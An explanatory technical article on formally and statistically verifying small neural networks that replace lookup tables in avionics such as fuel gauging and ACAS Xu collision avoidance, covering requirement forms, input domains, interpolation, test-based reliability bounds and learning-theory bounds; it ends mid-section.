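# Verifying small neural networks against the functions they replace in avionics, over the whole input space

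## The function, the network and the two ways of checking it

Much of the software on board an aircraft computes functions of a few numbers. For example, it may calculate the volume of fuel in a tank from the fuel's height and the tank's tilt, or use another aircraft's distance, bearing and speed to decide whether to turn. Engineers often store such a function as a lookup table, which contains output values at the points of a grid and a rule for inputs between them. Some of these tables are now too large for the computers that have to store them. A small neural network can approximate the same function with far fewer stored numbers, and *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* describes such replacements as an emerging trend in safety-critical control and navigation systems.

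Verification compares the network with the reference function it replaces, which is usually a table with its interpolation rule and sometimes a simulation code. The input domain is the box of permitted inputs, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each. The tolerance is the largest permitted difference between the network and the reference function. An engineer can measure the actual difference on a sample of inputs, as developers do with almost every neural network. If the network has only a few input variables, the engineer can also check the whole domain.

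### Why designers replace the table

Fuel gauging is the older of the two standard cases. A tank in an aircraft's wing is roughly a box, with stringers and other small structures inside it. Sensors measure the height of the fuel at certain points and software converts height to volume, but the same height means a different volume when the tank pitches or rolls. Budd reported in *Height-volume characteristics of a fuel tank* (2007) that Airbus used lookup tables relating height to volume at a set of pitch and roll angles, and that the amount of data became a problem as its tanks grew more intricate. The company asked a study group of mathematicians whether suitable functions could replace the tables. The height-volume curves were hard to approximate because the way the fuel meets the tank's geometry gives them kinks.

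Zakrzewski, in *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent assigned to Simmonds Precision Products, complains more generally that tables become cumbersome as the number of inputs rises. With 20 grid values per input, a table of three inputs has 20³ = 8,000 entries and a table of five has 20⁵ = 3.2 million. Five inputs is a realistic number, since Zakrzewski describes the state of a tank by two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the magnitude of the acceleration. A network with n inputs, one output and a single layer of p neurons (its elementary computing units) between them needs np + 2p + 1 stored numbers, which for five inputs and 50 neurons comes to 351. Each further input adds only 50 numbers to this network, but multiplies the size of the table by 20. These counts do not show whether 50 neurons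 can reproduce a particular tank within the tolerance.

Memory is a much tighter constraint in collision avoidance. ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, issues advisories that tell the pilot or autopilot how to manoeuvre. It has five in the horizontal plane: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3.0 degrees per second. The designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which repeated decisions have partly random outcomes, and used dynamic programming to score each advisory in each situation. The result is a table of scores indexed by seven variables: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous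 advisory.

The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Its designers shrank it by a factor of about 180 by dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly. The remaining 120 million points have five scores each, and these 600 million numbers still take up more than 2 GB. Julian and colleagues estimated that anything under 120 MB would suit legacy avionics. Even the latest variants of one GE Aerospace flight management computer have only 512 MB of memory, according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. A cheap laptop could hold the table, but certifying new computer hardware for an aircraft is slow and expensive, and a table that fits the old hardware avoids that process.

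Julian and colleagues considered other kinds of compression before settling on a network. Methods that exploit the table's symmetries did not shrink it enough. Decision trees split the input space by a series of threshold tests and store an average score at the end of each branch. They did shrink the table, but trees of up to 100 MB gave a different best advisory from the table's at more than 6% of the grid points. A single neural network with about 600,000 stored numbers occupied 2.4 MB and gave a different best advisory at 2.02% of the points.

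There was also some hope that the networks would perform better than the table. For an input between grid points, the table uses the nearest point, so its scores jump from cell to cell, whereas the network's output is continuous. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a probability of near mid-air collision of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table, but they reversed the direction of their advisories somewhat more often (0.0314 against 0.0270). Differences this small would hardly justify the work of certifying a neural network, so saving memory remains the main reason to use one.

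### What the network computes

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction through a sequence of layers, starting with the input layer. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a stored weight, then adds up the products and a stored bias. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the neuron then outputs max(0, z), where z is this sum, so positive sums stay the same and negative sums become zero. The whole layer computes v′ = max(0, Wv + b), where v holds the numbers it receives, W the weights and b the biases. The layers between the input and output layers are called hidden layers. The output layer usually leaves out the comparison with zero.

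Urban (2024), in *Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, gives an example small enough to work by hand, with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and two outputs. The neurons of the first hidden layer compute

- a₁ = max(0, −0.31x₁ + 0.99x₂ − 0.63)
- a₂ = max(0, −1.25x₁ − 0.64x₂ + 1.88)

For the input (1, 1), the sums in the first hidden layer are 0.05 and −0.01, so a₁ = 0.05 and a₂ = 0. The second hidden layer computes max(0, 0.40a₁ + 1.21a₂) = 0.02 and max(0, 0.64a₁ + 0.69a₂ − 0.39) = 0, since the second sum is negative. The output layer then computes 0.26 × 0.02 + 0.45 ≈ 0.455 and 1.42 × 0.02 − 0.45 ≈ −0.422. The network's 18 stored numbers determine its outputs for every input.

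Lowering the first input to 0.9 raises the sum in the second neuron to 0.115, which turns the neuron on and changes the outputs to about 0.495 and −0.206. As long as no neuron switches on or off, each output is a linear formula in the inputs. When a neuron switches, a different linear formula applies, and the two formulas agree at the switching point. The function as a whole is therefore piecewise linear, a surface made of flat facets, which makes its properties much easier to prove.

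An optimisation algorithm sets the weights during training, which starts from random weights and a large set of inputs with known reference outputs. The algorithm runs the network on a batch of these inputs and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the reference outputs. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. To train their single large network, Julian and colleagues passed the whole table through it 1,200 times, which took four days on four graphics processors.

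When trained with mean squared error as the loss function, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. The scores of the best and second-best advisories are often close, and a small error in either can reverse their order. Julian and colleagues therefore increased the penalty for errors that lower the best advisory's score or raise another's, and agreement on the turning advisories rose to 90–94%.

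A second training run from a different random start gives different weights, and this is one source of the reputation of neural networks for unpredictable behaviour. It has no bearing on the finished product. Once the developers freeze the weights, the network is a fixed list of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero. Urban writes the example above as about a dozen lines of ordinary code with no random element in them, and the same input gives the same output every time. Zakrzewski builds on exactly this distinction. On his argument a verifier can ignore how the weights came about, and a frozen feed-forward network should be no more difficult to certify than the table it replaces. (He sets aside recurrent networks, in which earlier inputs affect later outputs.)

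The claim about determinism is surely right, but it isn't enough to support the claim about certification. An entry in a table affects the output only in the cells around it, so an engineer can inspect the table piece by piece. An engineer can't inspect a network this way. When Julian and colleagues removed the weakest connections from their network, the advisories changed in scattered places across the input space, as one would expect when a weight in an early layer feeds into everything after it. A frozen network is a definite function, but an engineer can learn very little about its outputs by reading its weights.

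Most of the later work relies on small networks that Julian and colleagues built because the single large network was too slow. It took 50 times as long as a table lookup, and a system that may face 30 intruders has one second between advisories for hundreds of evaluations. They split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation, and trained a small network on each. Only one of the 45 runs for any given situation, and the running time fell to 0.97 of the table's.

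Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe an early prototype set of these networks. Each has 5 inputs (the remaining variables: distance, two angles and two speeds), 5 outputs (a score for each advisory), and 6 hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, or 50 to a layer. The number of weights and biases follows:

| Part of the network | Calculation | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|
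| First hidden layer | 50 × (5 + 1) | 300 |
| Five further hidden layers | 5 × 50 × (50 + 1) | 12,750 |
| Output layer | 5 × (50 + 1) | 255 |
| One network | | 13,305 |
| All 45 networks | 45 × 13,305 | 598,725 |

At four bytes each, this is about 2.4 MB, which agrees with Katz and colleagues' figure of less than 3 MB. Julian and colleagues report 45 neurons per layer and about 11,000 stored numbers per network, so the versions seem to have differed slightly. Pagetti (2023) reports a reduction from 4 GB to 3 MB, starting from a larger figure for the tables. By any of these figures, the networks fit easily into the computers that could not hold the tables.

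### A sample of inputs, or all of them

Test-set evaluation measures the error on a finite sample of inputs kept out of training. Developers run the network and the reference function on each input and report figures such as the average difference, the largest difference, or the share of inputs on which the two give different advisories. If the sample resembles what the aircraft will meet in service, these figures are a fair estimate of how the network will usually behave, but they do not bound the error at inputs outside the sample. Even large-scale simulation has the same weakness. Katz and colleagues point out that 1.5 million simulated encounters, the basis of an earlier certification effort, cannot prove that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour between them.

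When exhaustive verification succeeds, its result holds for every input in the domain. If the inputs can take only finitely many values, a computer can try them all. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, deliberately make the inputs finite by rounding each one before the network receives it. Continuous inputs are too many to try, so the check has to cover whole regions at a time. Zakrzewski's method for fuel gauging does this by limiting how far the error can grow between evaluated points. Katz and colleagues use an algorithm that searches a region for a counterexample, an input at which the required property fails. If the search finishes without finding one, the property is proved for that region. All of these guarantees are relative to the reference function, so if the table gives a bad advisory, a network that matches it perfectly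 gives the same one.

How much this matters depends on what the function does. Aviation standards assign airborne software a design assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety, and require more evidence at the higher levels. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have used conventional assurance methods for machine-learning components up to level C, such as a runway-sign classifier, but that these methods are insufficient above level C.

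Replacing a table is one of the most favourable cases for exhaustive verification in machine learning. The inputs are few, and their limits are known before training. Pagetti describes the operating domain of ACAS Xu as a set of predefined input ranges. In HCAS, an open-source simplification of the horizontal system, the distance to the intruder runs from 0 to 56,000 feet and each of the two angles covers a full circle. Most importantly, the correct output is known for every input. Zakrzewski's procedure assumes that a simulation model can generate reference values at will, and a table with an interpolation rule trivially satisfies this assumption. Christensen and colleagues use the entire table for both training and testing. They regard the task as compressing a known function with as little loss as possible, with no unseen data to which the network would have to generalise.

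A network that looks for a runway in a camera image has none of these advantages. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Each pixel value is bounded, but almost all the images within those bounds are visual noise, and no one knows how to specify which ones a camera on an approaching aircraft could capture. There is also no table or formula that gives the correct output for an arbitrary image. Developers can compare the network's outputs with human labels for a collection of images, but they have no reference value for computing its error on any other image.

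## Stating what the network must match, and over which inputs

Let N be the network, g the reference function, B the input domain and ε the tolerance. The basic requirement is:

for every x in B, |N(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε

A single input can refute this statement, so a verifier searches for an x in B at which |N(x) − g(x)| > ε. If it finds one, an engineer can confirm the violation by running both functions on that input. No individual input, however, can refute a target such as "an average error below 1%".

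A very small example shows the form. Let the reference function be g(x) = x² on the domain [0, 1], let the tolerance be 0.07, and let the network have one input and two ReLU neurons:

N(x) = 0.5 max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5)

Below 0.5 the second neuron is off and N(x) = 0.5x. Above 0.5 both neurons are on and N(x) = 1.5x − 0.5. Subtracting x² gives the error on each half:

- for 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, N(x) − g(x) = x(0.5 − x)
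- for 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1, N(x) − g(x) = (x − 0.5)(1 − x)

The error is zero at 0, 0.5 and 1, and is largest halfway between these points, at 0.25 and 0.75, where it is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The requirement therefore holds, with 0.0075 to spare. With a tolerance of 0.06 it would be false, and every input between 0.2 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 0.8 would be a counterexample. Because we can work out the answer here by algebra, we can use the example to check any other method.

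Solvers need the requirement in a form that a machine can read. The usual one is VNN-LIB, a query language that many solvers use in an annual competition. A query limits the inputs and then describes the violation, while the network itself stays in a separate file. For the example, the two conditions are:

```
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (or (> (- Y[0] (* X[0] X[0])) 0.07)
            (> (- (* X[0] X[0]) Y[0]) 0.07)))
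```

X[0] is the input, Y[0] is the output, and each operator comes before its operands. The second condition is true when the output is more than 0.07 above or below x². The language permits the product of two variables, but a particular solver may not support it.

The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, and solvers adopted incompatible variants of it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) supplies a grammar and defines exactly what each query means. It also requires users to declare the number type of each input and output, which matters because networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits, while solvers often reason about exact real numbers. A query can now include several networks, which helps when the reference function is itself a network. Engineers previously had to merge the two networks into a single model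 that differed from the one they deployed.

N has to include all the code between the inputs and the final result. In the original ACAS Xu table, for example, the score for "clear of conflict" drops suddenly if the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft, flying straight on, would pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Far from the intruder, the drop is at least 15 points. Julian and colleagues found that networks reproduced this step badly, so for their final networks they removed it from the training data and used ordinary code to subtract it from the output. Comparing the networks alone with the original table would therefore show a large error throughout these states, although the complete software has no such error.

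### Tolerances, one-sided bounds and advisories

The basic form has several variants, and the right one depends on what the rest of the aircraft does with the output.

| Requirement | What must hold for every x in B | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided tolerance | −ε ≤ N(x) − g(x) ≤ ε | Fuel quantity |
| One-sided bound | N(x) ≥ g(x) | Braking distance |
| Same advisory | N and g give their highest score to the same advisory | Collision avoidance |
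| Selected property | If x meets condition P, then N(x) meets condition R | Never advise clear of conflict when the intruder is near |

A two-sided tolerance suits a quantity that a person or another program reads as a number. For fuel gauging, Zakrzewski computes the lower and upper limits on N(x) − g(x) separately, so the two sides need not be equal. An engineer might allow a gauge to read up to 50 kg too low but only 10 kg too high, since a high reading hides a shortage.

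Sometimes an error in one direction is dangerous and an error in the other is only wasteful. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, require N(x) ≥ g(x) throughout the domain. Their examples include the braking distance of an autonomous vehicle and the amount of a resource that a critical action will consume, where an underestimate could kill someone. (For the load that a structure can carry, the dangerous error is an overestimate.) A network that always outputs the largest value of g would satisfy N(x) ≥ g(x), so a second requirement must keep the network close to g. For functions that never decrease as an input increases, their training method guarantees the one-sided bound, but they measure closeness only by experiment.

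The network for x² also meets the one-sided bound. Both expressions for its error are products of nonnegative factors, so the network never underestimates x². If the requirement were N(x) ≤ g(x), every input except 0, 0.5 and 1 would be a counterexample.

In collision avoidance, the pilot or autopilot receives only the advisory, not the scores, so Christensen and colleagues require the network to give the same advisory as the table at every state in the discretised input space. They note that this is strictly stronger than any accuracy target. The system does not allow certain sequences of advisories, such as a climb straight after a strong descent, so the network and the table must choose the highest score from the same permitted advisories. The comparison also needs a rule for ties, because Julian and colleagues report that many states in an earlier table for the vertical system had identical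 scores for the available advisories.

A network can match the table's scores within a tolerance and still give a different advisory. Suppose the table scores a left turn at 10.00 and a right turn at 9.90, and the network scores them at 9.94 and 9.96. Both errors are 0.06, within a tolerance of 0.07, but the network advises a right turn instead of a left. If every score is within ε of the table's, the advisory is certain to stay the same only where the table's best score leads its second-best by more than 2ε, or 0.14 here.

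Leads this small are common. The single large ACAS Xu network had a root mean squared error of only 0.923 on scores whose standard deviation is about 18, yet it still changed the 2% of advisories mentioned earlier. If the reference function varies continuously, the lead shrinks to zero at the boundary between two advisories, so no tolerance above zero guarantees the same advisory there. Unless the network's boundary lies in exactly the same place, the two will disagree on a thin strip of inputs. For a region that contains a boundary, a workable requirement is that the network may give any advisory the reference function gives somewhere in that region. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier design that made such a comparison box by box.

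Agreement on the advisory, in turn, does not guarantee the same behaviour if other software uses the scores. Because its sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu scores several weighted estimates of the situation, adds up the weighted scores, and only then picks the highest. Suppose there are two estimates with equal weight:

| | Table: left | Table: right | Network: left | Network: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
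| First estimate | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Second estimate | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Sum | 12 | 17 | 12 | 9 |

The network and the table give the same advice for each estimate, left for the first and right for the second. But when the scores are summed, the table gives right and the network gives left. The same mismatch can occur when the system adds up scores for several intruders.

Julian and colleagues encountered such a case. Their system adjusts the scores just before it chooses an advisory. After a strong turn, for example, it lowers the scores for clear of conflict and the weak turns so that it does not end a strong alert too early. Their loss function had widened the gap between the best score and the rest, so the adjustments changed the networks' choice less often than the table's. In simulation, the probability of a reversed advisory was 0.0435. It fell to 0.0314 in the final networks only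 after the developers accounted for the adjustments in training. A same-advisory requirement should therefore refer to the advisory that the complete system issues or, if that is impractical, include a tolerance on the scores.

### Why a list of properties is weaker

Most work on the ACAS Xu networks has used the form in the last row of the table above. Jia and Rinard write it as "for every x, P(x) implies R(f(x))", where P picks out some of the inputs and R limits the output. One property in the standard set of ten requires a strong left turn when an intruder is close and in a certain position, even if the previous advisory was a weak right turn. In Jia and Rinard's version of the relevant network, 60 of the 860,672 input states (about 0.007%) satisfy this property's condition on the inputs, so a network could pass this check and still give wrong advisories for all the other states.

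Other properties cover much larger regions but constrain the output less. For the x² example, one could require that N(x) stay between 0 and 1. A network that outputs 0.5 for every input meets this requirement, but its error is 0.5 at both ends of the domain. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call the ACAS Xu properties "only sanity checks", which seems a fair description of such a list.

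If a network gives the table's advisory at every input, it has every property of this kind that the table has, including those no one thought to write down. If the network only matches within a numerical tolerance, the properties hold with slightly looser bounds. For example, if g(x) never exceeds 1, then N(x) never exceeds 1.07. However, a network that agrees with the table also has the table's faults, which checking a property written independently of the table might expose.

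### Three meanings of "the whole input space"

"For every x in B" is ambiguous until someone says what B contains. B could be the table's grid points, the rounded inputs that the running system can pass to the network, or every point in a continuous box.

The grid points are the smallest of these sets. The grid for each HCAS network has 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, or 53,792 points, and the 40 networks together have about 2.15 million. The grid for each of the nine networks for VCAS, the vertical counterpart of HCAS, has 4,053,465 points. Agreement at every grid point does not by itself guarantee anything about a network's output at a bearing of 13 degrees, because the bearings in the HCAS grid are 9 degrees apart.

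Input quantisation, the rounding step of Jia and Rinard, closes this gap by changing the system from f(x) to f(q(x)), where q is the rounding rule. For evenly spaced values with step s and starting value b, the rule is

q(x) = s × round((x − b)/s) + b

With a step of 9 degrees and b = 0, a bearing of 13 degrees becomes 9, and one of 14 becomes 18. The network receives only rounded values, so checking those values covers every input it can get. Christensen and colleagues also map each state in operation to the closest grid state. The rounded values may be more finely spaced than the table's, but the reference function then needs a rule for the extra points.

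The requirement must also specify whether the reference function receives the rounded input or the original one. Suppose the software rounds the input of the x² network to a multiple of 0.25. At all five possible values, the network's output is within 0.0625 of the square of the rounded input. But an input of 0.88 rounds to 1, so the network outputs 1. The square of the original input is 0.7744, so the error against it is about 0.226, more than three times the tolerance.

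HCAS has its own rounding rule for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Julian and Kochenderfer's table has entries for every second from 0 to 80, but their networks exist only for 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 seconds, and the software rounds down to the nearest of these. With 59 seconds left, it runs the network for 40. Comparing that network's output with the table's entries for 59 seconds would include the effect of this rounding, which a comparison with the entries for 40 seconds would miss.

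The continuous box contains every combination of values between the limits, so a proof over the box also covers the grid points and any rounded inputs inside it, as long as the reference function is the same. The box is the natural choice when the network runs directly on unrounded sensor values. The requirement should state the limits, which are easy to get wrong. Julian and Kochenderfer give the HCAS distance as 0 to 50,000 feet and the intruder's speed as 185 feet per second, while Christensen and colleagues, who follow the released code, give 56,000 feet and 200 feet per second. A proof within the first set of limits would not cover the second.

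### Values between the grid points

A table is only a list of stored values until someone adds a rule for inputs between them, and different rules produce different reference functions. With nearest-point lookup, the output is constant around each grid point and jumps halfway to the next. Linear interpolation takes a weighted average of the surrounding points. With two inputs, let s and t be the fractions of the way across the cell in each direction, and let v₀₀, v₁₀, v₀₁ and v₁₁ be the values at the corners. The result is

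(1 − s)(1 − t)v₀₀ + s(1 − t)v₁₀ + (1 − s)t v₀₁ + st v₁₁

Zakrzewski uses an interpolated table as his reference function for fuel gauging. The interpolation weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the output always lies between the smallest and largest corner values. He can therefore read the limits of the table's output directly from its entries.

The choice of rule can decide whether a network passes. Suppose a table of x² has only three entries: 0 at x = 0, 0.25 at x = 0.5, and 1 at x = 1. Linear interpolation between them gives 0.5x on the left half and 1.5x − 0.5 on the right, which is exactly the function that the network in the example computes.

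| Reference function | Largest difference from N | Within the tolerance of 0.07? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-entry table, interpolated | 0 | Yes |
| x² itself | 0.0625 | Yes |
| Three-entry table, nearest point | 0.375 | No |

The difference of 0.375 occurs around x = 0.75, where the nearest-point table jumps from 0.25 to 1 and the network outputs 0.625. More training could not reduce this difference, because a continuous function cannot stay closer to the table than half the jump's height on both sides of the jump, and half of that height is 0.375. Input quantisation would remove the difference, because if the software rounds every input to 0, 0.5 or 1 before running the network, the network's output matches the table's everywhere, provided the rounding and the table treat halfway points the same way.

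Sources disagree about how the original ACAS Xu tables score inputs between grid points. Christensen and colleagues write that the table-based systems interpolate the scores, and they describe their own rounding as a deliberate departure. But Julian and colleagues, whom they cite for this, describe "nearest-neighbor interpolation", which involves no averaging despite its name. Julian and colleagues worked with the table itself, so their account is more direct. If it is right, rounding to the grid reproduces the original rule, and a continuous network departs from it.

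### Inputs outside the limits

Sensors can deliver values outside B, so the requirement must define how to handle them. Zakrzewski assumes that the table's software has a "snap-to" rule, which replaces an input outside the domain with a nearby one inside it, and he applies the same rule to the network. For a single input x with limits a and b, the rule is usually min(max(x, a), b). Both functions then receive only points in B, so a proof over B is enough. The alternative is to guarantee that the calling software never passes a value outside the limits.

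Both the network and the reference function need the clipping rule. In the x² example, clipping changes an input of 1.2 to 1, where the error is zero. Without clipping, the network outputs 1.3 and the square is 1.44, so the error is 0.14, twice the tolerance. If the software clips only the reference function's input, the network still outputs 1.3 but the reference function outputs 1, so the error is 0.3.

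Angles need different treatment. A bearing of 190 degrees is the same direction as −170 degrees, so the software should convert it to −170 instead of clipping it to 180. The two ends of the range, −180 and 180 degrees, are also the same direction. An ordinary network receives them as two distant numbers and may give different outputs, so the check has to include both.

Separate limits on each input are not enough when the inputs depend on one another. In Zakrzewski's second application, the network estimates the fuel quantity directly from sensor signals such as pressure, temperature, acceleration and the travel time of an ultrasonic pulse. Most combinations of such readings do not correspond to any possible state of the tank, and the reference function has no value for them. He therefore defines the domain over the tank's state x. A simulation model h converts each state into sensor readings,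 and the requirement becomes

for every state x in B and every noise η within its limits, |N(h(x) + η) − g(x)| ≤ ε

The guarantee then covers only combinations of readings that the model can produce from a permitted state with permitted noise. A faulty sensor can cause a combination outside this set even when each reading is within its own limits.

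## What a test set can show

A network that replaces a known function is unusually easy to test, because the function supplies the correct output for any input. Gauffriau and colleagues worked with a six-input code that simulates a physical phenomenon on an aircraft. They ran it on 150,000 grid points and another 150,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the domain.

Developers usually report an average error and a worst observed error. For the network that approximates x², the average error over the whole domain is 1/24, or about 0.042, and the largest is 0.0625. A thousand random tests will typically give an average within 0.001 of the true one. The worst observed error is less reliable. It can rise with further tests but can never exceed the true worst error, so it gives only a lower limit on that error, while the requirement needs an upper limit.

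A good average can also hide large errors. An average error of 0.001 could mean an error of 1 on a thousandth of the domain and no error elsewhere. A high rate of agreement likewise doesn't show where the disagreements are. The HCAS networks of Julian and Kochenderfer give the table's advisory 97.9% of the time. If that figure refers to the 2.15 million grid points, they give a different advisory at about 45,000 of them. These points could lie harmlessly along the boundaries between advisories, or some could form a patch just in front of the aircraft. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), a study that outside organisations including Airbus Protect carried out for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, raises the same issue of how errors are distributed for a model with 95% accuracy.

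The test inputs should play no part in training, since a network can fit its training data closely and still do badly elsewhere. They should play no part in choosing between networks either. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, allow developers to evaluate several models on one test set, but warn that without careful control this invalidates the guarantees. With a reference function at hand, the engineer can simply draw a fresh test set each time. (Held-out data has no role when developers train on the complete table and check only its grid points.)

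### The bound from tests without a failure

Call an error above the tolerance a failure, and let p be the probability that a randomly drawn input causes one. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the standard binomial model. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

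(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that p is below about one in a thousand. Claiming one in a billion takes about 3 billion such tests. The 95% means that a network whose failure probability is above the limit would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time, not that this network has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

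Repeated testing needs control because each additional network tested raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. Suppose a team tests 20 networks, each with a failure probability of 3/n, and the networks fail on different inputs. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) studies assessors who start with cautious beliefs about the software and update them with each test. After a few failures, these assessors need about ten times as many tests as a more standard starting belief would require, and for some targets no number of later successes is enough. Developers would probably retrain the network after a failure. Retraining can change its output anywhere in the domain,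 so the test count has to restart from zero.

Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot support claims about life-critical software. Their example is a system that receives 10 inputs a second and whose probability of failure during a 10-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. The permitted failure probability per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, and testing one copy in real time would take over a million years. They accept that testing becomes feasible for a slow system whose tests can run much faster than real time, but point out that someone must also decide whether each answer is correct.

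A small network with a reference function largely escapes these objections. It needs no flight to run, and the reference function judges every answer. On a computer that makes a million comparisons a second, 3 billion tests take 50 minutes. Even the 10¹⁵ or so tests for Butler and Finelli's example would take a thousand such computers less than two weeks. The number of tests is therefore not always the main obstacle. (For HCAS it would be a strange way to spend the time, because 3 billion is 1,400 times the number of grid points.)

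### Drawing tests as operation draws inputs

The harder condition is that p refers to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose the tolerance for the x² network is 0.0624, slightly below its largest error. The error at a distance d from 0.25 or 0.75 is 0.0625 − d², so the network fails wherever d is less than 0.01. These two strips, each 0.02 wide, make up 4% of the domain. Uniform tests would correctly estimate p at 4%, but if the aircraft cruises for a long time with x between 0.245 and 0.255, every output during that cruise is a failure.

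If a network has five inputs and each stays within one tenth of its range in service, all the inputs in service come from 1/100,000 of the domain, and the failure rate there can be up to 100,000 times the rate in uniform tests. To support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion in such service, an engineer would need 3 × 10¹⁴ uniform tests. Sampling from the operating distribution avoids the need for these extra tests, but only if the engineer knows the distribution. Cima and colleagues consider it essential to any guarantee on unseen data that operating inputs match the distribution identified during development.

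Tests must also be independent. Inputs from a random number generator are independent for practical purposes, but those from flight records are not, because a hundred consecutive seconds of one encounter supply a hundred very similar inputs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. A long run without failures may mean only that the environment happened to supply easy inputs (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). For a fuel gauge, a month of smooth flights would supply such inputs.

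### How failures hide

The x² network matches the curve exactly at 0, 0.5 and 1, so tests at those points show zero error. A developer who trained and tested on the same grid could easily get this result. Random tests are more likely to find the failures. With the tolerance of 0.0624, each random test misses the failing strips with probability 0.96, so 50 tests all miss them with probability 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%. With 340 tests, the chance falls to one in a million.

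Adding tests helps much less when a network has more inputs. Suppose a network with five inputs fails only inside a box that covers 1% of the range of each. The box fills 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ of the domain. A million uniform random tests have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it, and even 3 billion have only about a 26% chance. A 95% chance requires 30 billion tests. The box can also fit between the points of a grid like the HCAS table, where neighbouring bearings are 2.5% of the range apart.

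The ACAS Xu networks contain real failures that are almost this rare. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) simulated whole encounters, with perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight, and counted near mid-air collisions rather than disagreements between the networks and the table. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 for aircraft whose vertical separation was shrinking. The same-altitude batches averaged 17.07 near mid-air collisions each. The others averaged 0.07, or seven in 150 million encounters, so at least 93 of those 100 batches contained none.

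An engineer who had run one of those clean batches could have correctly claimed a collision probability below 2 in a million. The actual rate was about 5 in 100 million, so collisions were still possible. Bak and Tran also searched backwards from every possible collision, using rounded states, then replayed what they found on the original networks. This usually produced a counterexample within a minute. In one, the system's own aircraft was flying at 964.1 feet per second, whereas its highest speed in the seven simulated collisions was 343.0. Random testing had therefore missed most of the danger and given a misleading picture of where it lay.

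### Bounds from learning theory

Generalisation bounds, which come from learning theory, put an upper limit on a network's error on new inputs. The limit is typically the training error plus a term that grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with the number of samples. Complexity matters because training selects one network out of a vast number, some of which would fit the samples by luck.

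One of the simplest bounds counts the candidates. If training chooses among M possible networks and finds one with no failures on n random samples, then with 95% confidence

p ≤ (ln M + 3)/n

An ACAS Xu network stores 13,305 numbers of 32 bits each, so the number of possible networks, M, is 2^425,760, and ln M is about 295,000. The bound based on M requires nearly 100,000 times as many samples as the zero-failure bound for the same claim. Each of the 45 networks has about 2.7 million table points for training. Even if these were random samples and the network matched all of them, the bound based on M would still allow a failure rate of 11%.

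Many of these bounds are too loose, but those that use more refined measures of complexity can be much tighter. The MLEAP study tried several of the refined bounds on aviation problems, including ACAS Xu, and reported precise bounds for networks of moderate size but inconclusive ones for deep networks. It also warns that some complexity measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation.

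Generalisation bounds are meant to give a guarantee from scarce data without setting much of it aside for testing. An engineer with a reference function can generate new tests at will, and the zero-failure bound needs no complexity term because the network is already fixed when the tests begin. Even a perfectly tight generalisation bound would limit only an average error or a failure rate under some distribution of inputs, but the tolerance requirement concerns the largest error.

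### Statistical certification

Some researchers think a statistical guarantee is the right target. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying a network in two stages. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the network must withstand. The developer then uses sampling to show, at a stated confidence level, that the network's failure probability is below that limit.

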